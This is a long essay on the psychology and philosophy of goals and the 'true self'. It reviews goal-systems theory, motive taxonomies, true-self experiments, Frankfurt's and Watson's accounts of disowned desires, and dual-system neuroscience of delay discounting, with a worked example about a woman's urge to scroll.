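### One means, several goals

In a simple hierarchy every means has one purpose. In Arie Kruglanski's goal systems theory, set out in *A theory of goal-systems* (Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues, 2002), a single means can serve several goals, a property he calls multifinality, and people can usually reach a goal by several means. Scrolling may relax Mara, keep her up to date with her friends and help her avoid an awkward email. People with several goals in mind can avoid a conflict by finding a means that advances them all, but fewer means will qualify. *The multifinality constraints effect* (Köpetz, Faber and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments on this narrowing. A habit like Mara's could therefore be strong because it serves several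 goals at once, including some that she approves of.

Kruglanski, Baldner and colleagues also explain why people often don't do what they like best. Mara's liking for reading leads to a desire only if she prefers the prospect of reading to her present state. The desire becomes a goal only if reading seems feasible, and the goal affects her behaviour only while it is dominant and she has picked a means to it. At ten in the evening, when she is tired and has her phone in her hand, the process could stop at any of these steps. This would account for the scrolling even if the urge were entirely her own, but it would not explain why she minds. Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts could have the same dominant goal and choose the same means, yet still differ in their attitude to that goal.

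### How people sort goals

Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, looked for structure in a much larger set of goals. They collected 161, mostly from earlier research, and asked 489 people in the United States to group similar ones. They counted how often each pair was grouped together, then used cluster analysis, which merges similar items into larger and larger groups, to produce a tree with three main branches.

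| Branch | Largest groups within it |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Morality and virtue; religion and spirituality; self-actualisation |
| Communion | Social relating; family; health; avoidance |
| Agency | Mastery and competence; financial and occupational success |

None of these is a branch of base desires. "Having sexual experiences" is close to "being in love". Recreation falls under Meaning, in the same large group as wisdom and self-knowledge, while having a good job falls under Agency. Procrastination and avoiding effort both fall under Communion. Mara's scrolling would therefore fall under Meaning if she called it recreation and under Communion if she called it procrastination.

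But this is weak evidence against the division claim, because Talevich and colleagues told people to set aside their own values and sort by theme. A contented smoker and a desperate one would probably put "being physically healthy" in the same box. The tree also doesn't rank goals as means and ends. Honesty falls under Meaning roughly as sparrows fall under birds, and nobody needs to be honest in order to have meaning.

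Researchers agree only partly about the top of the tree. The contrast between agency and communion recurs, including in interviews by Braithwaite and Law, but Talevich and colleagues describe their separate Meaning branch as new. Shalom Schwartz asked people in many countries to rate how important various values were to them, and found a circle of ten groups, with power opposite concern for everyone's welfare. In Talevich and colleagues' tree, power and morality are unrelated. Grouzet's team asked people in 15 cultures to rate 57 goals and found two dimensions, one running from intrinsic to extrinsic goals and the other from self-transcendence to the physical self. The second comes closest to the old picture of higher and lower desires, although people who rate bodily pleasure as important are, if anything, endorsing it.

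The counts differ even more. Benjamin Wilkowski's team, whose work ZME Science covered, has four categories: prominence, inclusiveness, negativity prevention and tradition. Chierchia, Przyrembel and colleagues (2021), in *Navigating Motivation*, argue for at least seven motives. In *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, Aunger, Foster and Curtis (2021) derived 15 from evolutionary theory and found 14 of them in the answers of 500 people in the UK. They write that psychologists have not agreed on which motives exist or how many. The results probably depend a good deal on the starting list and on whether people judge the similarity or the importance of the items on it.

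### What survives of Maslow's order

Maslow ranked needs by urgency, so his hierarchy, unlike the others, predicts that people should get little from esteem or self-fulfilment until they are fed and safe. Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested this with the Gallup World Poll, which covered 155 countries between 2005 and 2010. According to the University of Illinois, the poll's questions covered food, shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and emotions. Meeting the needs on Maslow's list was associated with greater happiness worldwide, but the order in which people met them made little difference. Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that Maslow was "largely correct", with the important exception that people can report good relationships and self-actualisation while their basic needs are partly unmet.

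This does less damage to Maslow's claim about motivation than his critics might hope, because Tay and Diener measured which needs people had met and how they felt, not what they were motivated to pursue. Someone who is short of food can enjoy her friends and still think mostly about food. Kenrick and three colleagues kept a weaker form of Maslow's idea, as Talevich and colleagues explain. In Kenrick's revision, some needs, such as safety, take priority when something triggers them, but needs overlap and new ones appear as people grow up. Self-actualisation is not among the main categories, which end with finding a mate, keeping one and raising children.

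### Ends that a person rejects

A researcher who wants to know what a goal is for can keep asking "why?" David Hume imagined such an interview in the eighteenth century. A man says he exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't say why he hates pain. Hume concluded that avoiding pain was an ultimate end.

Suppose Mara wants to be an editor because she would love the work. She reads new novels because editors need to know them, and she scrolls just because she likes it. Reading is a means to a career for her, and scrolling is an end. Yet she endorses the reading and wishes the urge to scroll would go away.

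So a goal can be an end without being endorsed, or a means without being base. The opposite pairings are also possible. Mara might love a novel for its own sake and be glad that she does, or want to flatter an editor to get a job and be ashamed of wanting to. Following people's reasons to the end is therefore not a reliable way to find their deep goals. A critic also can't reject a means-end hierarchy on the grounds that it leaves no room for disowned desires, because a person can have both. Repeated questioning is further limited because Mara can report only the reasons she knows about, and she may prefer the respectable ones.

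Means can also become ends. Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, proposes that people's most general goals develop from inbuilt "basic values" such as food, safety and admiration. The brain works out which general goal would best secure these across many situations, and the person then pursues that goal for its own sake. In Rigoli's invented example, Alexander the Great chooses between conquest, philosophy and luxury. The table shows how likely each goal is to lead to a rewarding experience in three settings.

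| | Battlefield | Palace | City square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

If the settings are equally common, conquest does best, so Alexander pursues it everywhere, even in the palace, where he would get more out of drinking. These are hypothetical numbers that illustrate a theory, but Rigoli also points to experiments in which animals learn to associate a token with food and then work for the token even if their work never brings them food. If human ideals develop in a similar way, Mara's love of literature could have started as a way to win admiration. We couldn't tell from its place at the top of her hierarchy whether it came from a separate, nobler source.

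### Goals that organise a life

A defender of the division claim can accept all this and still argue that the goals people endorse tend to be the ones they arrange many others around. Höchli and colleagues make a strong case that such goals matter. They argue that the highest goals express who a person wants to be, guide choices in many situations and help people resist temptation. In one study they cite, people who thought about why vitamins mattered to them took more of them over the next two weeks. In another, fundraisers who read about how their work helped others raised more money for up to a month.

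Endorsed goals and high-level goals may also be alike in how long they last. Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues note in *A Meta-Analytic Review and Conceptual Model of Goal Adjustment* that people who run into difficulties can switch to another means and keep the same higher goal. They also cite studies in which people found it harder to give up goals they pursued for autonomous reasons.

This is a reasonable argument for expecting an overlap, but the experiments vary how much people think about a purpose. They don't compare purposes people endorse with purposes they disown. A disowned goal can also organise a life, as when an unwilling addict borrows money, lies to his family and chooses where to live for the sake of the drug. Many goals that people happily endorse, such as taking an afternoon nap, organise almost nothing. *The Structure of Goals*, a thesis from North Dakota State University,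 measured how far each person's goals formed a hierarchy based on whether the goals were intrinsic or extrinsic, which at least allows for the match to vary. A more direct test would ask people to map which of their goals serve which others, including urges, and to say separately which they would rather be without. If the goals served by the most others were nearly always endorsed, a means-end map would be a useful but fallible guide to deep goals.

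### Inferring one value from another

Even without that result, knowing what someone's goals are for makes their other wants easier to predict. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) applies this to teaching AI systems what people value, which is difficult because people never get to show their attitude to most possible outcomes. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, despite knowing nothing about the cousin's history with scorpions. Almost everyone wants to avoid injury, and a scorpion could injure him.

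On this account, the value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other things they value:

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over every other outcome *x* that *o* affects

Impact is the expected value of what happens to *x* if *o* occurs, minus its expected value if *o* does not occur. Suppose a publishing job is worth 100 to Mara and missing out is worth 0. If she thinks regular reading would raise her chances from 10 to 25 per cent, the impact of reading is 25 − 10 = 15. If she also enjoys reading, and that enjoyment is worth 5, the total value of reading is 20. An observer who knew she wanted the job could predict that she would value a publishing course too, even if she had never heard of one.

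A prediction like this can fail if a means has already become an end. If Mara now values reading for its own sake, she may keep reading after she gives up on publishing. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what to do about values that rest on false beliefs. If someone smokes only because they think it is harmless, should an AI help them get cigarettes, or go by what they would want if they knew the truth? An extrapolation model needs a rule for such cases, but the formula uses whatever the person currently believes.

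The formula also gives no special role to disowning a desire. Suppose that scrolling is worth 12 to Mara in itself, minus 5 because it slightly reduces her chance of getting the job. Its total value is 7, so she values scrolling, though less than reading. The formula could include her wish to be rid of the urge by assigning a negative value to the outcome "still wanting to scroll". But the wish would then be just another item in the sum, with no authority over the rest. Watson had already objected that Frankfurt's second-order volitions were just more desires.

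## The view that the deep self reflects moral judgement and social approval

Many people would still say that Mara's wish to be rid of her urge to scroll is more truly hers than the urge is. Some psychologists and philosophers think they can explain this reaction without supposing that motivation has levels. They argue that people call a desire deep when they approve of it. A related suspicion is that people endorse whichever goals earn them other people's approval, which would mean that they endorse goals out of a wish for status.

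Most of the evidence comes from experiments on the true self, psychologists' term for who people think someone is "deep down". These experiments measure people's beliefs about the true self, and people can hold these beliefs whether or not a true self exists.

### Stories about people who change

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) gave people short stories about someone whose behaviour had changed. In their first study, 130 people read about changes for the better (a deadbeat father becomes a loving one), changes for the worse (the reverse) and neutral changes, such as switching from a PC to a Mac. Half the participants read about a father who improved and half about one who got worse, so only the direction of the change varied. Participants then said whether each change was caused by the person's true self, which the researchers described as the deepest and most essential aspect of someone's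 being, by the surface self, meaning things the person had learned from society or others, or by neither.

People credited good changes to the true self more often than bad ones. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study with 803 Americans as a registered report, which means that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. Both teams measured the effect with partial eta squared, the share of variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for after excluding the variation explained by other factors in the analysis. Whether a change was good, bad or neutral accounted for .39 of this remaining variation in the original study and .20 in the replication. The effect roughly halved but was still large by the standards of psychology.

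Lee and Feldman also added some questions of their own. The table gives the average answers.

| | Good change | Bad change | Neutral change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes credited to the true self, out of four | 2.72 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| How true the person now is to their deepest self (nine-point scale) | 6.81 | 5.23 | 5.74 |
| How far the change reflects the true self (0 to 100) | 68.4 | 54.9 | 45.7 |
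| How far the change reflects the surface self (0 to 100) | 47.4 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

Good changes scored higher than bad ones on all three measures of the true self. But approval can't be the whole explanation, because bad changes scored higher than neutral ones on two of the three. Readers seem to think that becoming a bad parent reveals more about someone than buying a Mac does, although they presumably don't disapprove of buying a Mac. In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman review other evidence that people treat moral traits as central to who someone is. For example, frontotemporal dementia mainly damages moral capacities, and relatives of people who have it report a bigger change "deep down" than relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease do.

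In the bottom row, people saw bad changes as less deep than good ones, but not as more superficial, meaning picked up from other people. This also counts against the view that people sort motives into deep and superficial by whether they approve of them, since that view predicts that bad changes should look more superficial.

Nearly everyone agrees that neglecting a child is bad. For their second study, Newman, Bloom and Knobe wrote stories on which Americans disagree. In some, the person moves in a conservative direction, as when an atheist becomes religious or a promiscuous person becomes monogamous. In others the move is liberal, as when a sexist becomes an egalitarian. Participants rated how far something deep within the person had always been calling them to the new way of life. Lee and Feldman's participants gave these average ratings on a nine-point scale:

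| | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal participants | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservative participants | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Readers on each political side saw the true self in the changes they favoured. The effect size measures how much the gap between the two kinds of story depends on the reader's politics. It was .04 in the original study, with a margin of error that extended to zero, and .35 in the replication. American politics may have become more divided between the two studies, but Lee and Feldman also changed the rating scale. Nobody has shown which of these explains the larger effect.

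Most of the disagreement was about the conservative changes. Ratings of those rose from 4.34 among extreme liberals to 7.03 among extreme conservatives, while ratings of the liberal changes fell only from 6.22 to 5.54. The "liberal" stories included a greedy person who becomes generous and a vandal who stops attacking abortion clinics, and many conservatives would welcome both changes. The smaller difference in those ratings therefore still fits the idea that people attribute a change to the deep self when they approve of it.

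### Sandra's heroin and Jim's racism

Joshua Knobe, who helped run the 2014 experiments, uses these findings to argue against Frankfurt's idea that a desire is a person's own if the person wants to be moved by it. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024), he describes three versions of a woman called Sandra.

In the familiar version, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Most readers feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. In Knobe's reversed version, Sandra feels a visceral aversion to heroin, but her friends use it, and she wishes she could lose the aversion and fit in. She rejects the aversion just as she rejected the craving, so on Frankfurt's account it should seem equally alien. Knobe reports that people tend to see it as part of her true self. In the last version, Sandra is a student who keeps staying up at night to read about subject A, but whenever she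 reflects, she concludes that she should study subject B and wishes she didn't want to study A. Neither subject is better than the other. Knobe says most people think the desire she rejects on reflection is the one that belongs to her true self.

Knobe concludes that people see the craving as alien because it is a craving for heroin, and that second-order desires don't drive the intuition at all. He speculates that the mistake arose because the urges people reject in real life are usually bad, so philosophers rarely came across one that was bad or rejected but not both.

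In the reversed heroin case, though, Sandra wants to lose her aversion to please her friends, so readers may discount her wish because it comes from peer pressure, not because heroin is bad. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) avoid this problem in an older experiment, reported in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*. They told 54 students about a man named Jim. In one version, Jim lives among people who believe in racial equality, agrees with them, and wishes he could stop feeling drawn to discrimination. In the other, he lives among racists, agrees with them, and wishes he could stop feeling drawn to equality. Jim agrees with his neighbours in both versions, so a distaste for conformity can't explain any difference between the students' answers.

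Participants rated several statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree), so lower numbers mean more agreement.

| | Pull towards equality | Pull towards discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| His true self draws him to it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| He actually values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His feelings draw him to it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him to it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

The last two rows show that participants understood both stories in much the same way, agreeing that Jim's feelings pulled him one way and his beliefs the other. They still thought the rejected urge was more likely to be his true self, and more likely to be one of his values, when they shared it themselves. This is a problem for Watson's account as a description of ordinary thinking, because Watson takes people's values from what they would say in a cool moment, and Jim would say that his own race should come first.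 But the study was small, and the averages for equality are only about one point on the agreeing side of the scale, so the students only leaned towards thinking that Jim was an egalitarian underneath.

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe found a similar pattern in judgements about weak will. In one version of their story, a hired killer decides to quit but then kills again for the money. In another, he decides to carry on but then, swayed by the feeling that killing is wrong, looks for other work. In both versions he acts against his own decision. Across this story and a similar one about a robber, participants' agreement that the character had shown weakness of will averaged 5.73 on a nine-point scale when he acted badly and 2.74 when he acted well. If people used "weak-willed" to mean only failing to do what one has decided to do, the two averages should have been about the same.

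### Gut feeling against careful thought

Knobe gives no figures for the student torn between two subjects. The closest test is in *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, which reports four experiments with 3,399 American adults. In the first, 1,199 people read about choices in which a person's gut feeling favoured one option and careful deliberation favoured another. Half the choices were neutral, such as buying a sandwich, and half involved doing something wrong, such as stealing one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person truly wanted to go ahead.

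*Supplemental Online Materials (SOM) for The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports that participants thought the person more likely to want the action if the gut favoured it (an average of 3.44) than if deliberation did (3.18). The difference was 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread). The difference between neutral actions (3.98) and bad ones (2.63) was 0.91 standard deviations, about five times as large. So the moral quality of the action mattered far more than which kind of thinking supported it, as Knobe would expect.

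The evidence that people side with the gut when nothing moral is at stake is weaker. In the neutral stories, an estimated 54.5 per cent of participants said that the gut revealed the person's authentic preference and 42.5 per cent said that deliberation did, a gap that could be due to chance. Participants clearly favoured the gut for coffee and sandwiches, but they split almost evenly over recommending a product and changing a supplier. The overall preference for the gut was clear when the story mentioned deliberation first, but disappeared when it mentioned the gut first. A later experiment with 800 people used neutral choices such as Mac or PC and cat or dog. Participants favoured the gut more in these choices than in political ones, which is better support for Knobe.

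None of these stories quite matches the student's situation. She wants to stop wanting subject A, whereas someone who intuitively prefers a cat but prefers a dog after deliberation may be happy to have both inclinations. The experiments compare two ways of reaching a preference, and a person can disown a preference reached in either way.

The stories about wrongdoing are closer to the two heroin cases, and in them people seem to think that whichever faculty favours the right act reveals the authentic preference. When the gut favoured the bad act, 51 per cent of participants chose deliberation and 15 per cent chose the gut. When deliberation favoured the bad act, the answers almost exactly reversed, with 46 per cent choosing the gut and 15 per cent choosing deliberation.

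Few people say that they use moral judgement to identify someone's authentic preference. When the researchers asked another 200 people what generally reveals that preference in a moral decision, 56 per cent chose gut instinct, 30 per cent careful thought, and only 11.5 per cent whatever is good or right. If someone asks Mara how she knows that reading is the real her, she may sincerely describe a method she doesn't use.

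In the same work, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think that a person torn over abortion, immigration, guns or climate change truly preferred the Democratic option, but the difference was only 0.20 standard deviations. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on Lee and Feldman's figure of .35 for politics. Perhaps readers project their own views less when a story specifies what the person's gut and head each favour.

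The last experiment in the series tested cause and effect. The researchers told some participants that a person undecided about abortion had a fundamentally good true self, and told others it was fundamentally bad. They measured the distance between participants' own view of abortion and the preference they attributed to this person, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average distance was 2.13 for the good person and 2.75 for the bad one. Believing that someone is good deep down makes people more inclined to think that person agrees with them deep down.

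### One standard for oneself and another for other people

Mara and a friend may disagree about which of her desires is really hers, even if they share every moral opinion. In *Authentic for Thee But Not for Me*, Garrison, Rivera and colleagues (2023) gave people stories in which someone either acts on an impulse or controls it. Participants judged impulsive actions more authentic when the story was about another person, and self-control more authentic when it was about themselves. If Mara and her friend followed this pattern, Mara would say that her evenings with a novel show who she is, and her friend would say that her time on the phone does.

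Self-control usually looks better than giving in, so Garrison and colleagues tested whether this explained the result. In one study they described the same behaviour as impulsive to some participants and as controlled to others. Participants then judged impulsive actions more authentic in other people, but no longer judged either kind more authentic in themselves. When the researchers pooled their studies and adjusted for how positive each action was, positive actions seemed more authentic, and so did impulsive ones, especially in others. Much of people's tendency to see their own self-control as more authentic therefore seems to come from the fact that it is more flattering.

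Mata and Vaz, in *Self-other differences in the perceived authenticity of attitudes expressed toward social groups*, found a similar difference using people's real answers. They asked 216 people to rate their attitude to ten groups, including homeless people and terrorists, first as fast as possible and then with unlimited time. Later the participants judged how authentic each set of answers was. Half knew the answers were their own, while the researchers told the other half that these were the most common answers of earlier participants. People judged the slow answers more authentic than the fast ones only when they knew the answers were their own. Since everyone was in fact judging their own answers, the difference must come from whose answers they thought they were judging.

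People also differ in how they see their own restraint. In *True to which self?*, Kokkoris and colleagues (2019) ran 11 studies, including two pilots, with 3,264 participants. The more people relied on reason rather than feelings when making decisions, the more satisfied they were with resisting a temptation, which the researchers attributed to how authentic the choice felt. To someone who trusts feelings, turning down a second slice of cake may feel less like self-mastery and more like going against who they are. Frankfurt's view could accommodate such a person, who presumably approves of the desire for cake. The finding is harder to reconcile with the assumption that reflection reveals the real self in everybody.

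*Deciding to be authentic* (2022) reports five experiments on when people think others should choose by intuition. It finds that they recommend intuition when it matters that a choice be authentic, which suggests that many people don't consider careful thought the right way to find out what one deeply wants, even as an ideal.

### Agreement across cultures

The belief that the true self is good appears in several cultures, even though ideas about the self vary between them. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied this belief in Russia, Singapore, Colombia and the United States. Strohminger and colleagues report that people in all four countries tended to hold it, as did misanthropes, who think badly of people in general. In separate work, Tibetan Buddhists ranked moral traits as the most essential part of a person, even though their religion teaches that there is no self.

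People in different cultures may still disagree about which desires are deep. Strohminger and colleagues predict that if everyone locates the good in the true self, and cultures differ about what is good, then they should also differ about whose urges count as alien. Four countries are a small sample of the world's cultures, and several scholars who discussed the review online questioned how far its cross-cultural claims extend. Strohminger remarks in *Nina Strohminger's response* that this issue "seems to have touched a nerve".

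The belief also has exceptions. People who score high on psychopathy give moral traits less weight when they judge whether someone is still the same person. In the third of their 2014 experiments, Newman, Bloom and Knobe described a man who, on reflection, thinks homosexuality is acceptable but feels a strong distaste for gay people. Many participants assigned both the belief and the distaste to his true self. Frankfurt would ask which of the two the man sides with, but these participants seem not to have thought he needed to choose.

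### Endorsement as a bid for approval

The experiments so far are mostly about how people judge others. The other sceptical view concerns why people endorse their own goals. Suppose Mara's friends admire readers and make jokes about people who are always on their phones. She may disown the urge to scroll because they would think less of her for it. Deci and Ryan's theory already covers part of this under introjected motives, where people act out of guilt or pride. But a sceptic can go further and say that even when Mara embraces a goal wholeheartedly, with no sense of pressure, she does so because it makes her look good.

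Some research on authenticity fits this view. Rivera, Christy and colleagues (2019) argue in *Understanding the Relationship Between Perceived Authenticity and Well-Being* that people use feelings of authenticity to tell whether they are living up to a shared cultural idea of a good life. They also warn that reports of authenticity partly reflect how positive the behaviour is. Guenther et al. (2023) propose that people feel authentic when they see themselves in a flattering light, and flatter themselves more when they feel authentic.

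Lee and Feldman's participants rated how good their own true self was, from 0 to 100, and then the average person's. They gave themselves 82.8 and other people 71.8. This contradicts Strohminger and colleagues' conclusion from earlier research that people see everyone's true self as equally good, and it may suggest some vanity. In *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, participants who imagined facing the choice themselves were also more reluctant to say that they truly wanted to do something wrong. Their average rating was 2.31, compared with 2.95 for someone else, and neutral actions showed no such gap. However, this gap could reflect self-knowledge, since most people who fill in surveys don't want to steal sandwiches, and they know more about their own wants than about a stranger's.

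The most direct evidence on approval is Lee and Feldman's question about social norms. For each story, participants rated how far the change was in line with what society expects. These ratings correlated with true-self ratings, but weakly:

| Kind of change | Correlation with perceived norms |
|---|---|
| Good | .15 |
| Bad | .09 |
| Liberal | .21 |
| Conservative | .16 |

Even the largest of these correlations means that perceived norms explain only about 4 per cent of the variation in true-self ratings. When participants had to choose between the true self and the surface self, the correlations were near zero (−.01 for good changes and .02 for bad ones). In the first set of stories, perceived norms correlated much more strongly with how morally good participants thought a change was, mostly between .40 and .70. The weak link with the true self may therefore exist because people tend to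 think that what society expects is also right. Lee and Feldman describe these results as exploratory, and they didn't vary the norms themselves, so the results can't show that approval has a causal effect.

They do find the direction of the link "somewhat paradoxical". If being true to oneself means going one's own way, someone who defies convention should seem more authentic. Lee and Feldman suggest that belief in a moral true self might be socially useful, because it encourages people to restrain urges that others would find unacceptable. But Jim's case counts against any simple version of this idea. The students who thought his true self favoured equality applied their own standards and sided with a desire that everyone around him condemned.

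In the online discussion of the review, Origgi suggested that the idea of a true self helps people defend their reputations. Strohminger replied that people also think well of other people's true selves, which does nothing for their own reputations. Strohminger and colleagues add that people think of nations, rock bands and even academic conferences as good in essence, and it is hard to see how this belief would benefit anyone who holds it. These points are a good answer to the claim that self-interest explains the belief in a true self. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that people choose which goals to endorse with their audience in mind, since Mara could believe that everybody is good deep down and still take up novels to impress her friends.

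The status thesis is plausible but largely untested. A correlation between norms and judgements about fictional strangers does not show why people endorse their own goals. In a better experiment, researchers would ask people to list the urges they would rather not have, and tell half of them that colleagues would read the list. If the two groups listed different urges, this would show that an audience at least affects what people say. To show that it affects what they endorse, the researchers would have to find that the difference lasted after the audience had gone. They could also compare people whose friends admire different things. If status drives endorsement, someone who moves from a circle of readers to a circle of gamers should come to endorse different ways of spending an evening.

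### Mistaken beliefs about real things

A defender of the division claim can reply that these findings concern only people's beliefs about motives, which could be wrong even if the division is real. Medieval physicians, for example, had confused ideas about the heart, but the heart still existed. Strohminger and colleagues go further than saying people are confused. They call the true self a fiction, because what counts as part of it depends on the observer's values and because no evidence seems able to overturn people's beliefs about it. For example, people will say that a scoundrel is good deep down even if nothing the scoundrel has done suggests it.

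The International Cognition & Culture Institute's *Is there really no such thing as the true self?* replies to the sceptics by comparing belief in the true self to belief in Thor. People who thought that Thor threw lightning were wrong about where it came from, but the lightning was real. Similarly, people may be wrong that the true self is always good and still be referring to a real source of some of their desires. The sceptics' conclusion therefore doesn't follow from their experiments, but the comparison doesn't show that such a source exists. The idea of a true self is also a poor guide to where to look for one, because people apply it according to their politics.

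The reply works best for Frankfurt, whose account never depended on observers. Jim's wish to be rid of the urge is a fact about Jim, even if conservatives and liberals disagree about him and both may be wrong. The account does not depend on moral approval either, since it counts the willing addict's craving as his own. The experiments do undermine one kind of support that philosophers have relied on, which is readers' agreement that the unwilling addict's craving is alien to him. If readers agree mainly because they disapprove of the drug, their agreement is weak evidence that the addict's own attitude is what matters.

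The experiments are also direct evidence that what counts as deep depends on who is judging. A panel of outsiders asked to pick out Mara's deep goals would be influenced by their own morals, and if Garrison and colleagues are right, they would also give more weight to her impulses than she does. Asking Mara instead would avoid the panel's politics, but her wish to think well of herself would still affect her answers.

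The status thesis needs a different answer because it is about motives, not just beliefs about them. If Mara endorses reading only because it impresses people, her endorsement comes from an ordinary social desire, and it is hard to say why it should outrank the urge to scroll. But an endorsement can outlast the reason it began, just as a means can become an end. If Mara would leave her phone in the kitchen even if nobody could ever find out, then her endorsement of reading influences her in a way that her friends' approval doesn't explain.

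## Whether urges and endorsed goals come from separate brain systems

If Mara's urge to scroll and her wish to read came from different parts of her brain, that would support the division claim without relying on anyone's moral views. Neuroscientists have debated a similar question for two decades. Some think that an impulsive system and a patient system compete to control behaviour. Others think that the brain works out one overall value for each option and people choose the option with the highest value. Most of the experiments are about money or snacks, so they bear less directly on desires that people disown than they seem to.

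*Can we have a second helping?* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes two accounts of self-control. In traditional dual-system theories, a "hot", automatic system produces impulses, a "cold", reflective system keeps long-term goals in view, and self-control means overcoming the impulses, usually by conscious effort. The rival account holds that "there is nothing special about long-term goals". People weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each option, and we call it self-control when long-term considerations outweigh the others.

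Evidence for two systems would help Watson more than Frankfurt, because only Watson's account needs independent sources of motivation.

### Impatience for rewards that are available now

The two-system view of money and time starts from an odd pattern in people's choices. Someone who can have $10 today or $11 tomorrow may well take the $10. Offer the same person $10 in a year or $11 in a year and a day, and they will probably prefer to wait. Economists describe this with a formula for present-biased discounting. A reward of size *u* that arrives after *t* days has this value today:

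value = *u*, if *t* = 0

value = β × δ^*t* × *u*, if *t* is more than 0

The number δ is slightly below 1 and reduces the value a little for each day of waiting. The number β, between 0 and 1, is a one-off reduction for anything that isn't immediate. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.999, the two choices come out like this:

| Choice | Value of the $10 | Value of the $11 |
|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 10.00 | 0.7 × 0.999 × 11 = 7.69 |
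| In 365 days or 366 days | 0.7 × 0.999^365 × 10 = 4.86 | 0.7 × 0.999^366 × 11 = 5.34 |

In the second row, β reduces both amounts by the same proportion, so it no longer affects the choice. The formula would also fit Mara if she decides at breakfast to read that night and then scrolls at ten o'clock, when the fun of scrolling is immediate.

In 2004 Samuel McClure and three colleagues proposed that β and δ reflect two different brain systems. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen, to scan 14 people choosing between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one. The payments ranged from $5 to $40, with delays of up to six weeks, and each person received one of the payments they had chosen. In some pairs the earlier payment was available that day, while in others both payments were at least two weeks away.

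When money was available that day, several areas that receive a strong supply of dopamine were more active. They included the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, in the middle of the front of the brain. Areas at the side of the frontal lobe and in the parietal lobe were active for every choice, whatever the delay, and more active when the choice was hard. When people could have had money that day but chose to wait, this second group of areas was more active than the first. McClure's team concluded that one system responds mainly to immediate rewards and competes with another that can also value distant ones.

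The researchers preferred the idea that the patient system helps people imagine future benefits, rather than mainly restraining impulses, because its lateral areas were active even when both payments were weeks away and there was no immediate temptation to resist. On this reading, each system pushes people towards a different option, much as Watson's valuational system and a raw appetite might.

Addiction researchers later built a broader theory on these results. In this theory, impulsive choices come from reward signals that the control areas fail to override, as Lakhani, Souther and colleagues (2026) explain in *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting*. Delay discounting means valuing a reward less the longer one has to wait for it.

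### Habits and plans

Motivation can also be divided in two by how the brain calculates what an action is worth. In model-free control, which produces habits, the brain stores a running estimate of how rewarding the action has been. In model-based control, it uses a model of how one thing leads to another to predict what the action would lead to this time and judge how good that would be.

A simple rule for updating the stored estimate is:

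new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Here α sets how fast the estimate changes. Suppose Mara's estimate for picking up her phone is 8, reading is worth 5, and α is 0.1. Then her friends leave the app, and scrolling is worth only 2. After one dull evening her estimate falls to 7.4, and it takes seven such evenings to fall below 5. If habit controls her behaviour, she will keep scrolling for a week after reading has become the better option. If she plans, she can switch to reading as soon as she hears that her friends have gone.

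Experimenters look for the same difference in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then let it eat until it no longer wants that food, and see whether it keeps pressing. If it does, it is probably acting from habit.

This distinction explains how people can do things they see no point in, but it doesn't match the one between disowned and endorsed desires. Someone can be glad of their habit of brushing their teeth, and an unwilling addict may plan carefully how to get the drug. Scholz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people with good self-control often rely on healthy habits instead of effort. If so, they often pursue their endorsed goals through habit.

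### One value for each option

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher, in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* (2007), offered a simpler explanation of McClure's results. Using fMRI, they found that activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex followed subjective value, meaning what a reward is worth to the person choosing. McClure's team had assigned all three areas to the impatient system.

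To estimate subjective value, researchers usually fit a curve to each person's choices:

subjective value = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

*A* is the amount of money, *D* is the delay in days, and *k* measures how impatient the person is. For someone with a *k* of 0.01, $40 in 30 days is worth 40/1.3, or about $31 today. For someone with a *k* of 0.05, it is worth 40/2.5, or $16. A brain area that tracks subjective value should therefore respond more strongly to this offer in the more patient person.

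This also suggests why McClure's team saw more activity when money was available immediately. To the impatient person, $20 today is worth $20, but $20 in two weeks is worth only about $12. Choices that include immediate money therefore tend to contain more value, so an area that responds to value would be more active even if it didn't respond specially to immediate rewards. McClure's team had anticipated this objection and tried to remove the effect of value from their data. But they assumed that people discount at a constant rate of 7.5 per cent a week, and present-biased people don't discount at a constant rate.

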